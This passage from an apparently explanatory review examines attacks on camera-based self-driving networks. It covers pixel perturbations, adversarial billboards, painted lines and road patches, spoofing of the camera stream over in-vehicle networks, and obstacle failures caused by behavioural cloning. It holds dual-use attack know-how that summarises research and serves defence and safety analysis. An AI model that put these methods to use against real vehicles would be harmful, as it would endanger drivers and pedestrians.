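| 4 | 0.4° | 2.8° | 37° |
| 8 | 0.7° | 3.2° | 61° |

*Average steering shift measured by Wu and colleagues, converted on the assumption that 1 means 25 degrees.*

The unit of ε is also unclear, but the values make sense as brightness steps out of 255. On that reading, the per-frame attack at ε = 1 had about 240 times the effect of noise that changed each pixel by one step. The simple weighted-sum network would give a ratio of several hundred for an image with 153,600 values, like the ones in this test. At the highest strengths, the average shift was larger than the range from straight ahead to full lock, so a real steering system would reach its limit before turning that far.

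The universal pattern stops improving at around ε = 2. In the weighted-sum example, the weights are the same for every image, so one pattern would work perfectly on all of them. In a real network, the gradient depends on the image, so brightening a pixel may push the steering right on one stretch of road and left on another. A fixed pattern therefore can't suit every image, and Wu and colleagues found that making it stronger raised the output for some images and lowered it for others.

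An attacker can calculate a universal pattern before the drive. While the car is driving, software only has to add the stored pattern to each frame, without seeing the frame first or having access to the network's gradients. Deng and colleagues found that their slowest per-image attack added about 0.10 seconds per image on Epoch, twice the interval between images at 20 frames a second, while their universal patterns added less than a thousandth of a second. This speed also makes universal patterns harder to catch with detectors that look for unusual computer activity. Speed is less of an obstacle for a single gradient-sign step, which Wu and colleagues ran at 20 to 30 frames a second on a laptop processor.

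In the simulator, the per-frame attack drove the car off the road within several seconds, and the universal pattern made the car hard to control at sharp corners. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the car left the road or how far it strayed from its line. By the bicycle model, a constant 2.8-degree steering error at 20 mph would carry the car across a 0.9-metre margin in about 1.1 seconds if the error is measured at the road wheels, or 4.4 seconds if it is measured at the steering wheel. That leaves the network time to correct its course on a straight road, but less in a corner. Other researchers have since tried universal patterns on a physical car.

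Universal patterns are weaker than image-specific ones only when both are allowed to distort the image by the same amount. Deng and colleagues' universal patterns changed the steering angle by more than 7.5 degrees on more than 96% of images, but the more successful type distorted the images more than the other attacks did.

Zhang and colleagues also applied a single pattern to every image in a clip, which shifted CILRS's steering by 29.2 degrees on average. They built a new pattern for each clip of 15 to 66 images and tested it on those same images. Each pattern therefore had to work on far fewer road scenes than one meant for an entire drive. All three networks tested, including CILRS, output speed control as well as steering, and the patterns targeted both.

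Zhang and colleagues' attack was much weaker on a network for real driving video, where it shifted the steering by an average of 3.54 degrees even with a higher budget. That network also takes in a record of how parts of the image move between frames, and the attack did not alter that record. The shift varied widely between clips. It was 8.15 degrees while the car was stopping behind a white SUV and 0.74 degrees on one straight street. All the tests used recorded images, so the shifts did not affect a car's actual path.

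### Digital attacks on trajectory planners

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong et al., 2026) describes attacks on four trajectory planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. The network scores each candidate from the camera images, and the planner follows the highest-scoring one. If a safe path and a dangerous one have similar scores, a small change to the image can give the dangerous one the higher score. The planner's output then jumps to a different path instead of shifting by a few degrees.

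The DERAIL attack altered only the front camera's image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps. It used the gradient to favour paths that drove forward regardless of traffic, went far to one side or braked abruptly. Bouzidi and colleagues then ran the chosen paths in NAVSIM, a simulation built from recorded traffic.

| Planner | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack |
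|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% |

*Share of scenarios with an at-fault collision, as measured by Bouzidi and colleagues.*

A budget of 2 steps was enough to cause collisions in 30% of a smaller set of GTRS-Aug scenarios. The attacker's objective also had a large effect. With the same budget, an attack aimed only at distorting the network's internal representation of the scene left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%. Such distortion doesn't change the chosen path if that path still gets the highest score.

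These collision rates come from NAVSIM, which doesn't fully close the loop. It simulates the car following the chosen path for a few seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and the planner receives no new images. The results don't show whether the planner would recover at the next frame. On Bouzidi and colleagues' hardware, calculating each altered image took one to two seconds, which is too slow to keep up with a live camera. The tested planners also had no separate safety check on the chosen path.

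Bouzidi and colleagues also digitally placed the same fixed patch on nearby vehicles in all scenes. This raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate to only 13.6%. They attribute the weaker effect to using one patch for many different scenes, but the patch also covered much less of the image.

Some newer systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that attacks on these systems have also been mostly digital.

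### Access to the camera stream

All these attacks work only if someone can change the image data before it reaches the steering network. Chernikova and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls one of the car's electronic control units, the small computers that run functions such as the engine and brakes. These units exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, which in many cars does not check who sent a message, so the compromised unit could pose as the camera.

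It seems easier for an attacker in that position to send false steering commands over the same bus. The same objection applies to the simulator attack by Wu and colleagues. Their software altered the images on the server that ran the network and sent out its steering commands, so it could have changed the commands instead. The CAN bus is also an unlikely route for video, because its classic form carries at most one megabit per second and a single uncompressed 640 × 480 colour image contains more than seven megabits.

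*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compared altering the camera images with altering the network's output, using small physical cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. Altering the output caused large steering deviations with little extra computing. An iterative gradient attack on the images also disturbed the steering but put a noticeable load on the car's processor. Changing the output is therefore simpler for an attacker who can reach both the images and the output.

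The best reply to the objection is that an attacker may be able to reach only the camera link. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) assume that the CAN bus is encrypted and monitored, as it is in many commercial products. They cite a demonstration in which the security company Argus hijacked an automotive camera connected by Ethernet. The video was unencrypted because of its size and the need for speed, and no digital signature protected the images from alteration. The paper's argument about access also applies to steering networks, but its crash results don't, because they come from a modular driving system.

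*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) supports this reply. It describes a tool that inserts images, or parts of images, into a video stream that uses a common camera protocol. In its scenario, an attacker who wants to steal a truck's cargo inserts a picture of a stop sign or red light so that the truck's own software brakes safely. This requires much less precision than a pattern of tiny pixel changes, but it shows that an attacker can alter a camera stream without taking over the controls. The difference in protection between the camera and control links may not last, because manufacturers could also sign or encrypt camera data.

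Another argument for altering the image instead of the steering command is that the change is harder to notice. Deng and colleagues argue that a driver would quickly spot a replaced camera picture on the car's display, but not a subtle change. This explains why an attacker would prefer small image changes to crude ones, but a small change to the steering command would not appear on the display either. A stronger argument is that an altered image could pass the car's own checks. Software that compares the network's output with the command reaching the steering motor would detect a false command but not an altered image, because the network really did calculate the resulting angle.

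Besides access to the stream, an attacker would usually need a copy of the network that the car is running. The attacks described here use that network's weights, or at least those of a similar network. When Deng and colleagues built altered images on one network and tried them on another, the images passed the threshold less than 10% of the time in 17 of 18 combinations and 30% of the time in the other.

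Some attacks disturb the camera hardware without access to the car's software. *AD²* (2026) lists sound waves that disrupt an image stabiliser and electromagnetic signals that interfere with the camera's circuits. These attacks blur the image or add coloured stripes rather than setting each pixel to a chosen value.

Bouzidi and colleagues give another reason for assuming full access to the network, which is that designers should plan for the strongest attacker. Interpreted this way, a digital attack measures how sensitive a network is but gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to exploit that sensitivity on a road.

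*Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of test scenarios for driving systems, treats pixel-by-pixel changes to the camera image as infeasible for a physical attack. A physical object has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and it usually fills only part of the view. However, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that physical attacks require no lasting access to the vehicle's systems, and that an attacker can repeat them in many places with cheap objects.

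## Billboards, painted lines and patches placed to mislead the network

An attacker who cannot access the camera stream can still change what is in front of the camera. Researchers have tried this with roadside billboards, lines and patches on the road, and patterns on other vehicles. These physical attacks give the attacker much less control over individual pixels than digital attacks do.

### What a physical pattern has to survive

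An attacker using a billboard can alter only a small part of the camera's view. Zhou and colleagues digitally added patterns to billboards in recorded driving scenes, where the boards filled between about 0.4% and 8% of the image.

An attacker who controls fewer pixels has to change each one more to get the same effect. In the weighted-sum example, changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 shifted the output by 0.1. With only 1% of those pixels, the attacker would have to change each of the 100 by 1.0, the full range from black to white, for the same shift. Physical patterns are therefore usually easy to see, and they avoid suspicion by looking harmless. A subtle pattern would also fail if the camera could not detect it from a distance.

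The pattern's appearance also changes as the car approaches. A board six feet wide spans about 3.4 degrees of the view from 100 feet away and about 17 degrees from 20 feet, so it covers roughly 25 times as much of the image. Sun and cloud alter its colours, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour the attacker calculates.

To cope with the changing view, researchers optimise one pattern over a whole sequence of images. To push the steering to the right, the attacker looks for the pattern Δ that maximises

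Σᵢ [f(xᵢ + pᵢ(Δ)) − f(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the *i*th image of the approach, and pᵢ(Δ) is the change that the pattern makes to that image at the correct size, angle and colour. Like a universal perturbation, the resulting pattern is a compromise between the images.

An attack optimised only on recorded images may also stop working once it starts to move the car off its original line, because the camera then no longer sees the recorded views.

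### Black lines in a simulator

One way around this problem is to let the network drive while testing each pattern. Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. They chose lines because most drivers would ignore them or take them for tyre marks. Their main target was a network that comes with CARLA and was trained by behavioural cloning. Its steering, throttle and brake commands drove the simulated car, so the test was closed-loop.

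The team varied the position and angle of the lines and recorded where the car went. Some patterns sent it into the opposite lane, off the road or into a collision, and pairs of lines caused more serious failures than single ones. The car left the road or crashed more often on right-hand bends than on straight roads or left-hand bends. Some patterns also worked on a second network, which had learned by trial and reward instead of copying drivers. This network was easier to mislead than the first.

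Trying every combination becomes slow as the patterns gain more freedom. For two lines with independent positions and angles, even a coarse grid requires 12,960 simulated drives of 20 to 40 seconds each. In a follow-up, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, used Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier drives where to look next. It fits a statistical model that estimates the score f(δ) of any untried pattern δ, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The next drive then tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

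E[max(0, f(δ) − y_max)]

Here y_max is the best score so far. A pattern can have a high expected improvement because the model predicts a high score for it, or because few similar patterns have been tested. An attacker needs a working copy of the network and a simulation of the road, but not the network's weights, because the method uses only the results of the drives.

For each manoeuvre, the search began with 400 random patterns and then chose 600 more.

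| Manoeuvre | No infraction | Entered opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

*Outcomes of 600 simulated drives per manoeuvre, as measured by Boloor and colleagues. One drive can count in several columns.*

These percentages measure how well the search found harmful patterns. Once it had found one, it could keep trying similar ones, so a line painted at random on a right-hand bend would cause a collision less than 95% of the time.

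The results also depended on what the search maximised. For the results in the table, it maximised the sum of the absolute differences between the steering with and without the lines. When Boloor and colleagues maximised the plain sum of the steering angles instead, the car left its lane in only 1% of the drives on the straight road.

The plain sum works badly there because, in the bicycle model, the sum of the steering angles at a constant speed measures the car's total change in heading. A car that swerves into the opposite lane and then straightens up has a sum close to zero, just like a car that never swerved. The 1% figure therefore reflects a weak search, and the straight road offered less protection than that figure suggests.

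Right turns still led to far more collisions. To find out why, Boloor and colleagues traced which parts of the image produced the strongest responses in the network during one right turn. Without the added lines, the network mainly followed the curve of the double yellow line and steered right, with an output of +0.58. When the lines were added, they produced the strongest responses and the output changed to −0.18, a left turn. In an ordinary left turn, the strongest responses came from a kerb and the output was −0.24. The team suspects that the network mistook the painted lines for a kerb and steered away from it. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single example.

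The shape of the road also affects whether the attack works. On a bend, the pattern only has to cancel the turn for the car to leave its lane, but on a straight road it has to cause a steering error and sustain it against the network's corrections. This network had learned to correct such errors because its training included drives that began from randomly shifted positions.

The team also tried to hijack the car at a three-way junction, making it take a different route without leaving its lane or hitting anything. The network received a navigation command to turn left, turn right or go straight, and the painted lines had to override it. The lines made the car go straight in 25.9% of attempts when the command was to turn right, and in 23.7% when it was to turn left. They made the car turn right in 14.8% of attempts when the command was to go straight, and in 14.3% when it was to turn left.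 Left turns were much harder to induce, succeeding in 1.4% of attempts when the command was to turn right and in none when it was to go straight. Because a hijacked car broke no traffic rule, people might not notice a problem until it was on the wrong road.

The simulator drew the lines directly onto the road surface, so the experiment did not test the effects of real paint, wear or a real camera lens. Other researchers have tested projected lane lines on a small physical car.

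### A billboard beside a campus road

Zhou and colleagues printed their patterns and tested them on a 6-by-4-foot billboard beside a straight campus lane. A person drove past at 20 mph in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk, while a camera recorded the approach from about 100 feet away. The team then ran the recordings through Dave_V1, a rebuilt version of DAVE-2, so the test was open-loop and the network's output did not steer the car.

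| Light | Intended direction | Predicted mean error | Measured mean error | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

*Steering errors measured by Zhou and colleagues. The predictions come from adding the pattern digitally to earlier recordings.*

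In all six conditions, the average error was in the direction the team intended. With a plain white board, the steering stayed almost straight at every distance, so the printed pattern, not the board itself, caused the errors. The printed patterns were weaker than their digital versions. The measured error was 23% to 68% below the prediction, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as only slightly smaller in many cases.

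Across the six conditions, 268 of 900 frames had an error above 19.8 degrees, the danger threshold the team derived from the off-track formula. Two conditions had no frames above the threshold. If the six recordings were about equally long, more than half of the 268 frames came from the board that pushed the steering left at dusk.

The average errors may matter more than the number of frames above the threshold. At 20 mph, a car covers 100 feet in 3.4 seconds. If the angles are at the steering wheel, then under the bicycle model a constant error of 26.44 degrees would use up a 0.9-metre margin in 1.4 seconds, and an error of 4.86 degrees would do so in 3.3 seconds. So even the two boards with no frames above the threshold might have taken a car out of its lane.

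This estimate is pessimistic for two reasons. In the sunny tests, the errors grew as the board filled more of the image, so the largest errors had little time to move the car. The network might also have steered back once the car had started to turn. The team prepared for changed views by optimising the patterns on approaches that drifted left and right as well as central ones. But the driver stayed in the centre of the lane during the test, so the test does not show what the car would have done if the network had been steering.

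### Which networks the billboard affected least

The roadside test used only one network, but on recorded images Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of DAVE-2 and their own trained copy of Epoch. They took seven scenes from three public datasets and digitally replaced a billboard in each scene.

Dave_V1's average error was above 10 degrees in six of the seven scenes. Dave_V2, which the team describes as poorly fitted to its training data, had average errors above 16.7 degrees in every scene. Dave_V3 was affected least, although its average error ranged from 0.44 to 25.01 degrees. Epoch's errors were generally between Dave_V3's and those of the other two networks.

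Dave_V3 trained on images cropped to the road surface. A billboard usually stands beside the road and above its surface, so cropping removes much of its pattern before it can influence the steering. Part of a nearby billboard may remain in the cropped image, which could explain why the steering error reached 25 degrees in one scene. NVIDIA's original DAVE-2 also cropped its images, so tests on rebuilt versions that use more of the scene may exaggerate how vulnerable the original was to billboards. Cropping does not protect against lines painted on the road, because they remain in the image.

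Dave_V3 and Epoch also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network. Zhou and colleagues argue that this weakens the pattern's effect, but engineers normally use dropout only in training, not when the network drives. More likely, training with dropout made the networks rely less on a few features that a billboard could imitate.

Epoch used dropout without the crop and its errors were in between, which suggests that both measures helped. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, because the networks also differed in their layers and training data. The roadside test didn't include the more resistant Dave_V3, so the errors measured there come from one of the more vulnerable networks.

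### Patches on the road surface

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested a road-surface attack on software that people use in their own cars. They used a printed pattern resembling a dirty road repair against a December 2019 version of OpenPilot's automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane under the driver's supervision.

OpenPilot is not a pure steering network, so an attacker has to distort the lane it detects and can't target the steering angle directly. The patch left the real lane lines visible, so a human driver could still see where the lane went.

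The software also limits how fast the steering can change. Sato and colleagues calculated that even if one attacked image produced a 90-degree steering command, a car at 45 mph would move at most 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next image arrived. A successful attack therefore has to mislead the system in many consecutive images, each taken from a position that depends on the earlier errors.

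To account for this, the team used a bicycle model to track the car's position and, like NVIDIA's 2016 simulator, warped the recorded images to match. It tested 80 scenarios from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. The attack counted as successful if the car moved 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard.

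The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios, depending on how visible the pattern was, and took about 0.9 seconds on average. A preliminary paper, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), had reported a car leaving its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. By the bicycle model, a car at 65 mph with a 15:1 steering ratio needs a constant steering-wheel error of only about 5 degrees to move 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds.

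Sato and colleagues asked 100 people whether, as supervising drivers, they would take over before reaching the patch, which was wider than a lane and at least 24 metres long. Despite its size, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the attack began to take effect, even with the most visible pattern. For the two less visible versions, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a clean road repair. People answering a survey may be more or less alert than people in a moving car.

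In a full driving simulator, the attack made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. In ten trials with a real car, wrong steering led to a collision with dummy obstacles every time, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. The team injected a stored attack into the real car's system instead of laying a patch on the road, so these trials do not show that a printed patch would have misled the car's camera.

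The result is reason for concern about steering networks, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on them would succeed. Limits on steering speed would slow such an attack too, but the attacker would not have to get past a separate lane detector or path planner. OpenPilot's software has also changed since 2019, so the success rates apply to an old version.

### A patch on the vehicle ahead

Another vehicle can also carry a patch, which Bouzidi and colleagues simulated in their 2026 test of four trajectory planners. They used software to add a patch to the nearest suitable vehicle in each recorded image, scaled to half that vehicle's apparent width and height. They optimised a separate patch for each driving log and tested it on the same log, so the results don't show how well a patch would work on a drive it wasn't optimised for.

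One measure was time-to-collision, an estimate of how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A scenario counted as unsafe if this time fell below a set limit.

| Planner | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.89% | 7.07% | 22.80% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.49% | 9.26% | 10.86% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.66% | 2.56% | 8.50% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83% | 1.01% | 2.64% |

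*Share of scenarios with an unsafe time-to-collision, as measured by Bouzidi and colleagues.*

Random patterns barely affected the three GTRS planners and had a modest effect on DiffusionDrive. Most of the optimised patch's effect on DiffusionDrive therefore came from the optimisation, not from covering part of a vehicle. The optimised patch hardly affected GTRS-DP, although altering that planner's camera pixels directly had caused collisions in half of the scenarios. A planner's vulnerability to digital attacks therefore poorly predicts its vulnerability to patches.

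Bouzidi and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which the overall driving score fell at all. The optimised patch succeeded against DiffusionDrive in 68.7% of scenarios, but a random pattern succeeded in 44.8%. The rates of collision and unsafe time-to-collision are more informative, because the success rate counts a trivial drop in score the same as a crash.

Some of the paper's patch results also come from few cases. In one driving log, the optimised patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, and a random pattern raised it to 25%. All the rates for that log are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the optimised patch increased collisions from two to four in 12 scenarios.

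The paper calls its evaluation closed-loop, but NAVSIM gives the planner no new images as the simulated car moves. On a real road, the patch would grow, shrink or leave the view as the two vehicles moved, and the planner would choose a new path several times a second. The increase from 4.9% to 22.8% shows that a patch can make DiffusionDrive choose a more dangerous path, but not how often the car would crash.

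### Attacks outside research

Researchers staged all of these attacks. In the one closest to ordinary driving, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put white stickers on a road without lane markings, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them as though they were a lane line. Sato and colleagues point out that lane-centring systems are meant for roads with markings. The test therefore took Autopilot outside its intended conditions, but it still showed a commercial system reacting to a physical pattern.

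Zhou and colleagues cite as a warning the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but that crash did not involve a planted pattern. These studies report no criminal use of such patterns, but that is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the patterns resemble advertising, tyre marks or road repairs and a crash investigator could easily overlook one.

There is also a practical reason to doubt that such attacks are common. Someone prepared to work in a traffic lane could leave an obstacle there, which requires no copy of the network and no optimisation. Human drivers would pass over a painted line unharmed, so an attacker could use one to single out cars that steer by camera, but this is little help to someone who just wants to cause a crash.

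## Why networks trained on human driving mishandle obstacles

An ordinary cardboard box in the lane, with no special pattern on it, may be enough to make a steering network fail, because behavioural cloning teaches a network what drivers usually do, and drivers rarely encounter a box. The training method also deals poorly with the few occasions when they do.

### How rarely debris appears in recordings

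For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for unusual situations. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. Debris is only one of 11 categories in that 0.03%, which also include construction zones and cyclists losing control.

At the same rate, DAVE-2's 72 hours of training data would contain about 78 seconds of unusual situations. NVIDIA also kept only stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, which would have removed many swerves around debris.

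Such rare images barely affect the training loss. If 0.03% of images show an obstacle that requires turning the steering wheel 10 degrees, a network that ignores all of them adds 0.0003 × 10² = 0.03 to its mean squared error. Chauffeur's typical error of 2.3 degrees corresponds to a mean squared error of 5.3, so ignoring all obstacles would raise it by about 0.6%. Steering slightly better on ordinary bends would lower the loss more than learning to avoid obstacles.

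In the General Motors paper *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019), Glassner, Gispan and colleagues warn that minimising average loss can hide large errors on rare events. They instead train only on the few per cent of images with the largest errors. If the worst 1% included every obstacle image, obstacles would make up 3% of the images the network learns from, up from 0.03%. This method cannot help with objects that never appear in the recordings.

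*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes merging 14 driving datasets and still finding too few rare scenes. Examples of evasive steering are also scarce. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes even overtaking and lane changes as rare events.

When obstacles are common in training, behavioural cloning can teach a network to avoid them. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) credits DAVE, a crash-prone model car, with being the first to avoid obstacles using an end-to-end network. In Islam and colleagues' simulator experiment, 21% of the training images contained hazards, and even the plain steering network got past the debris.

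A modest number of examples of unusual situations may not be enough on real roads. Xu and colleagues trained a path-planning model on about 11 hours of them, and its score for matching paths that human raters approved rose only from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10.

### Averaging left and right

More recordings would not solve a problem that comes from squared error itself. Suppose an object lies in the middle of the lane. A share *p* of drivers steer *s* degrees to the right, and the rest steer *s* degrees to the left. If the network outputs the angle *a*, its mean squared error is

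p(s − a)² + (1 − p)(−s − a)²

This is smallest at a = s(2p − 1), which is the average of the drivers' angles. If half the drivers steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right, the minimum is at zero, which steers the car straight into the object.

If the network steers straight, its mean squared error is 100, because every driver steered 10 degrees left or right. If it steers 10 degrees right, it matches half the drivers exactly but misses the other half by 20 degrees, so its mean squared error is 200. Avoiding the object therefore produces twice the error of hitting it. More recordings with the same split would not change this.

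An uneven split produces a swerve that is too weak. If three quarters of drivers go right, the best output is 5 degrees right. In the bicycle model, sideways movement is proportional to the steering angle, so the network's car moves half as far sideways as a driver's. If a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees at 27 metres from the object, the driver's car moves 1.5 metres sideways before reaching it, while the network's car moves 0.75 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move at least 1.15 metres to clear a box half a metre wide, so the driver's car misses the box and the network's car hits it.

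Average absolute error works better when more drivers swerve one way than the other, because the median angle minimizes it and lies on the majority's side. When drivers split evenly between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, every angle in that range has the same error, so the loss does not favor a swerve over a collision.

Glassner and colleagues make the same argument about obstacles, and *VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends it to networks that predict a whole path. Xu and colleagues show an example in which the model predicted a fast path between two acceptable manoeuvres, staying in the lane and changing lanes. The example does not prove that averaging was the cause, because their baseline is a fine-tuned language model, not a steering network trained on squared error.

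Averaging drivers' steering angles causes trouble only when similar images come with different angles. If a box lies near the left edge of the lane, most drivers pass it on the right, and the average angle still steers the car around it. The images also become less ambiguous once a driver has started to go around the object, because the camera view then shows which side the driver chose, but a network that never starts to swerve doesn't reach those clearer views.

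### Outputs with several modes

A network can avoid the averaging problem by outputting several possible angles with a probability for each. Glassner and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture, a probability curve made of several bell-shaped peaks:

p(θ) = Σₖ πₖ N(θ; μₖ, σₖ²)

The network outputs the centre μₖ, the width σₖ and the weight πₖ of each peak. The loss is −ln p(θ), where θ is now the angle the driver chose, so the loss is low when the curve is high at that angle.

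If drivers steer 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half, the best single-peak prediction is centred on zero with a width of 10 degrees, and its loss is 3.72. Two equal peaks at −10 and +10 degrees, each 1 degree wide, have a loss of 1.61. Training therefore favours the two-peak prediction, which gives almost no probability to driving straight ahead. When the car is driving, the software steers to the centre of the peak with the largest weight.

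Glassner and colleagues' system applied this method to whole paths and drove for more than 10 hours on a simulated highway without a collision. That result also reflects the system's other changes, including the training on large errors.

If two peaks have nearly equal weights, tiny changes in the image could make the network switch sides from frame to frame. The car would steer left, then right, and continue roughly straight ahead. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the side on which to pass each obstacle as a discrete choice and adds hysteresis, a rule that resists switching once the system has chosen.

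The VADv2 planner assigns a probability to each of 4,096 candidate paths taken from human driving. Its developers, Jiang and colleagues, chose paths that ended as far apart as possible, so the list may well include a sharp swerve. Training lowers the probability of paths that would hit another road user or cross the road boundary, but this penalty doesn't cover debris. A planner can therefore give a safe path a low probability because too few drivers in its training data took it. *CARIL* (2025) reports that most end-to-end imitation networks still predict a single value, typically trained with squared error.

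### Cues that work only on ordinary roads

On an empty road, the lane edges predict the driver's steering well, so a network can reach a low loss without learning anything about objects in the lane. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it works in the training data but fails when conditions change.

In a 2017 study by Bojarski and colleagues, the PilotNet network steered by lane lines and a few other cues but ignored a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. This was correct, since the line doesn't affect steering. But a plank across the lane would also appear as a nearly horizontal line, so the network might ignore it too.

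PilotNet responded to a partly hidden construction vehicle at the roadside, so it did not rely on painted lines alone. Its developers believed that no such vehicle had appeared in training. However, the method behind this finding shows which parts of an image affect steering, but not what they represent to the network. On roads without lane lines, parked cars mark the edge, and the construction vehicle may have served the same purpose. The tests did not include an object in the lane.

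PilotNet was trained to recover from off-centre positions, which could also make it worse at avoiding obstacles. When a car begins to move around a box, its camera records a similar off-centre view, so the network may steer it back towards the box. This is an inference from how the training data was made, and NVIDIA did not test it in that study.

Other shortcuts come from the driver's own actions. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, nobody has pressed the brake, so the light stays off. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) points out that a road hazard causes both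 the braking and the light.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks had the same design, but one also received the car's recent path. The network with this extra input predicted recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far, needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average). The collision counts varied widely, so the differences in distance and interventions make the result more convincing.

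Chauffeur takes a sequence of images, so it could learn to continue whatever the car has been doing. On a straight road that means driving straight, which gives a low error on recordings until debris appears. Single-image networks such as DAVE-2 and Epoch cannot copy a recent path in this way.

### When the network has no brake

A network that only steers cannot stop the car for a roadblock that closes every lane. Adaptive cruise control, which set the speed of NVIDIA's test car, may not stop it either, because such systems are designed mainly to keep a gap between the car and the vehicle ahead.

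Adding a speed output to the network solves only part of the problem, because averaging affects speed too. If half the drivers stop for an object and the other half go around it at 40 mph, the speed output with the lowest squared error is 20 mph. If the drivers who go around it are evenly split between left and right, the network also steers straight, so it hits the object at 20 mph.

In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained six networks to output speed and steering, including versions of PilotNet and Epoch. They edited road videos to add vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs or bad weather, and checked whether each network reacted as traffic rules required. The networks broke the expected rule in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the network and the country. These rates come from an open-loop test and cover signs and weather as well as objects. When 15 licensed drivers judged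 a sample of cases, they agreed with the automatic verdict only 66% of the time.

In one video, the team had added a red light. The network slowed down enough to pass the automatic test, but the drivers expected it to stop. Liang and colleagues explain that end-to-end networks rarely output a speed of zero because of bias in their training data. A network with the same bias might slow down for a roadblock and still hit it.

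### Whether debris acts like an adversarial perturbation

Islam and colleagues argue that debris or a roadblock can compromise a steering network in the same way as an adversarial perturbation. They tested debris but not an adversarial attack, so their experiment doesn't compare the two. Both can produce a wrong steering angle, and the network may give no warning, but the two differ in most other respects.

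Someone can place a roadblock deliberately, so intent alone does not distinguish obstacles from adversarial inputs. Unlike an adversarial pattern, a roadblock blocks a car regardless of the software it runs. A supervising driver who sees debris has an obvious reason to take over, but would usually miss a digital perturbation and might mistake an adversarial billboard for a strange advertisement.

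An obstacle can change an image more or less than a digital attack does, depending on how the change is measured. A box 60 centimetres wide and high, 20 metres from a camera with a 60-degree view and a 640 × 480 image, could wreck the car but covers only about 0.1% of the image. If it changes each pixel value it covers by 100 brightness steps out of 255, its largest single change is far above the 8 steps that many digital attacks allow. But with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the box's change has an L2 norm of about 12, while changing every pixel value by 8 steps, which people can hardly see, has an L2 norm of about 30.

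The most important difference between an adversarial billboard and debris is how the car should respond. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists tests that require steering to stay almost the same when the weather or light changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes rules that require the car to slow down when a pedestrian or vehicle appears ahead. The first kind of rule is appropriate for an adversarial billboard, and the second is appropriate for debris.

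Attack studies usually count a large shift in the steering output as a failure. By that measure, a network is perfectly robust if its output stays the same when a box appears in the car's path, even though the car is about to hit the box.

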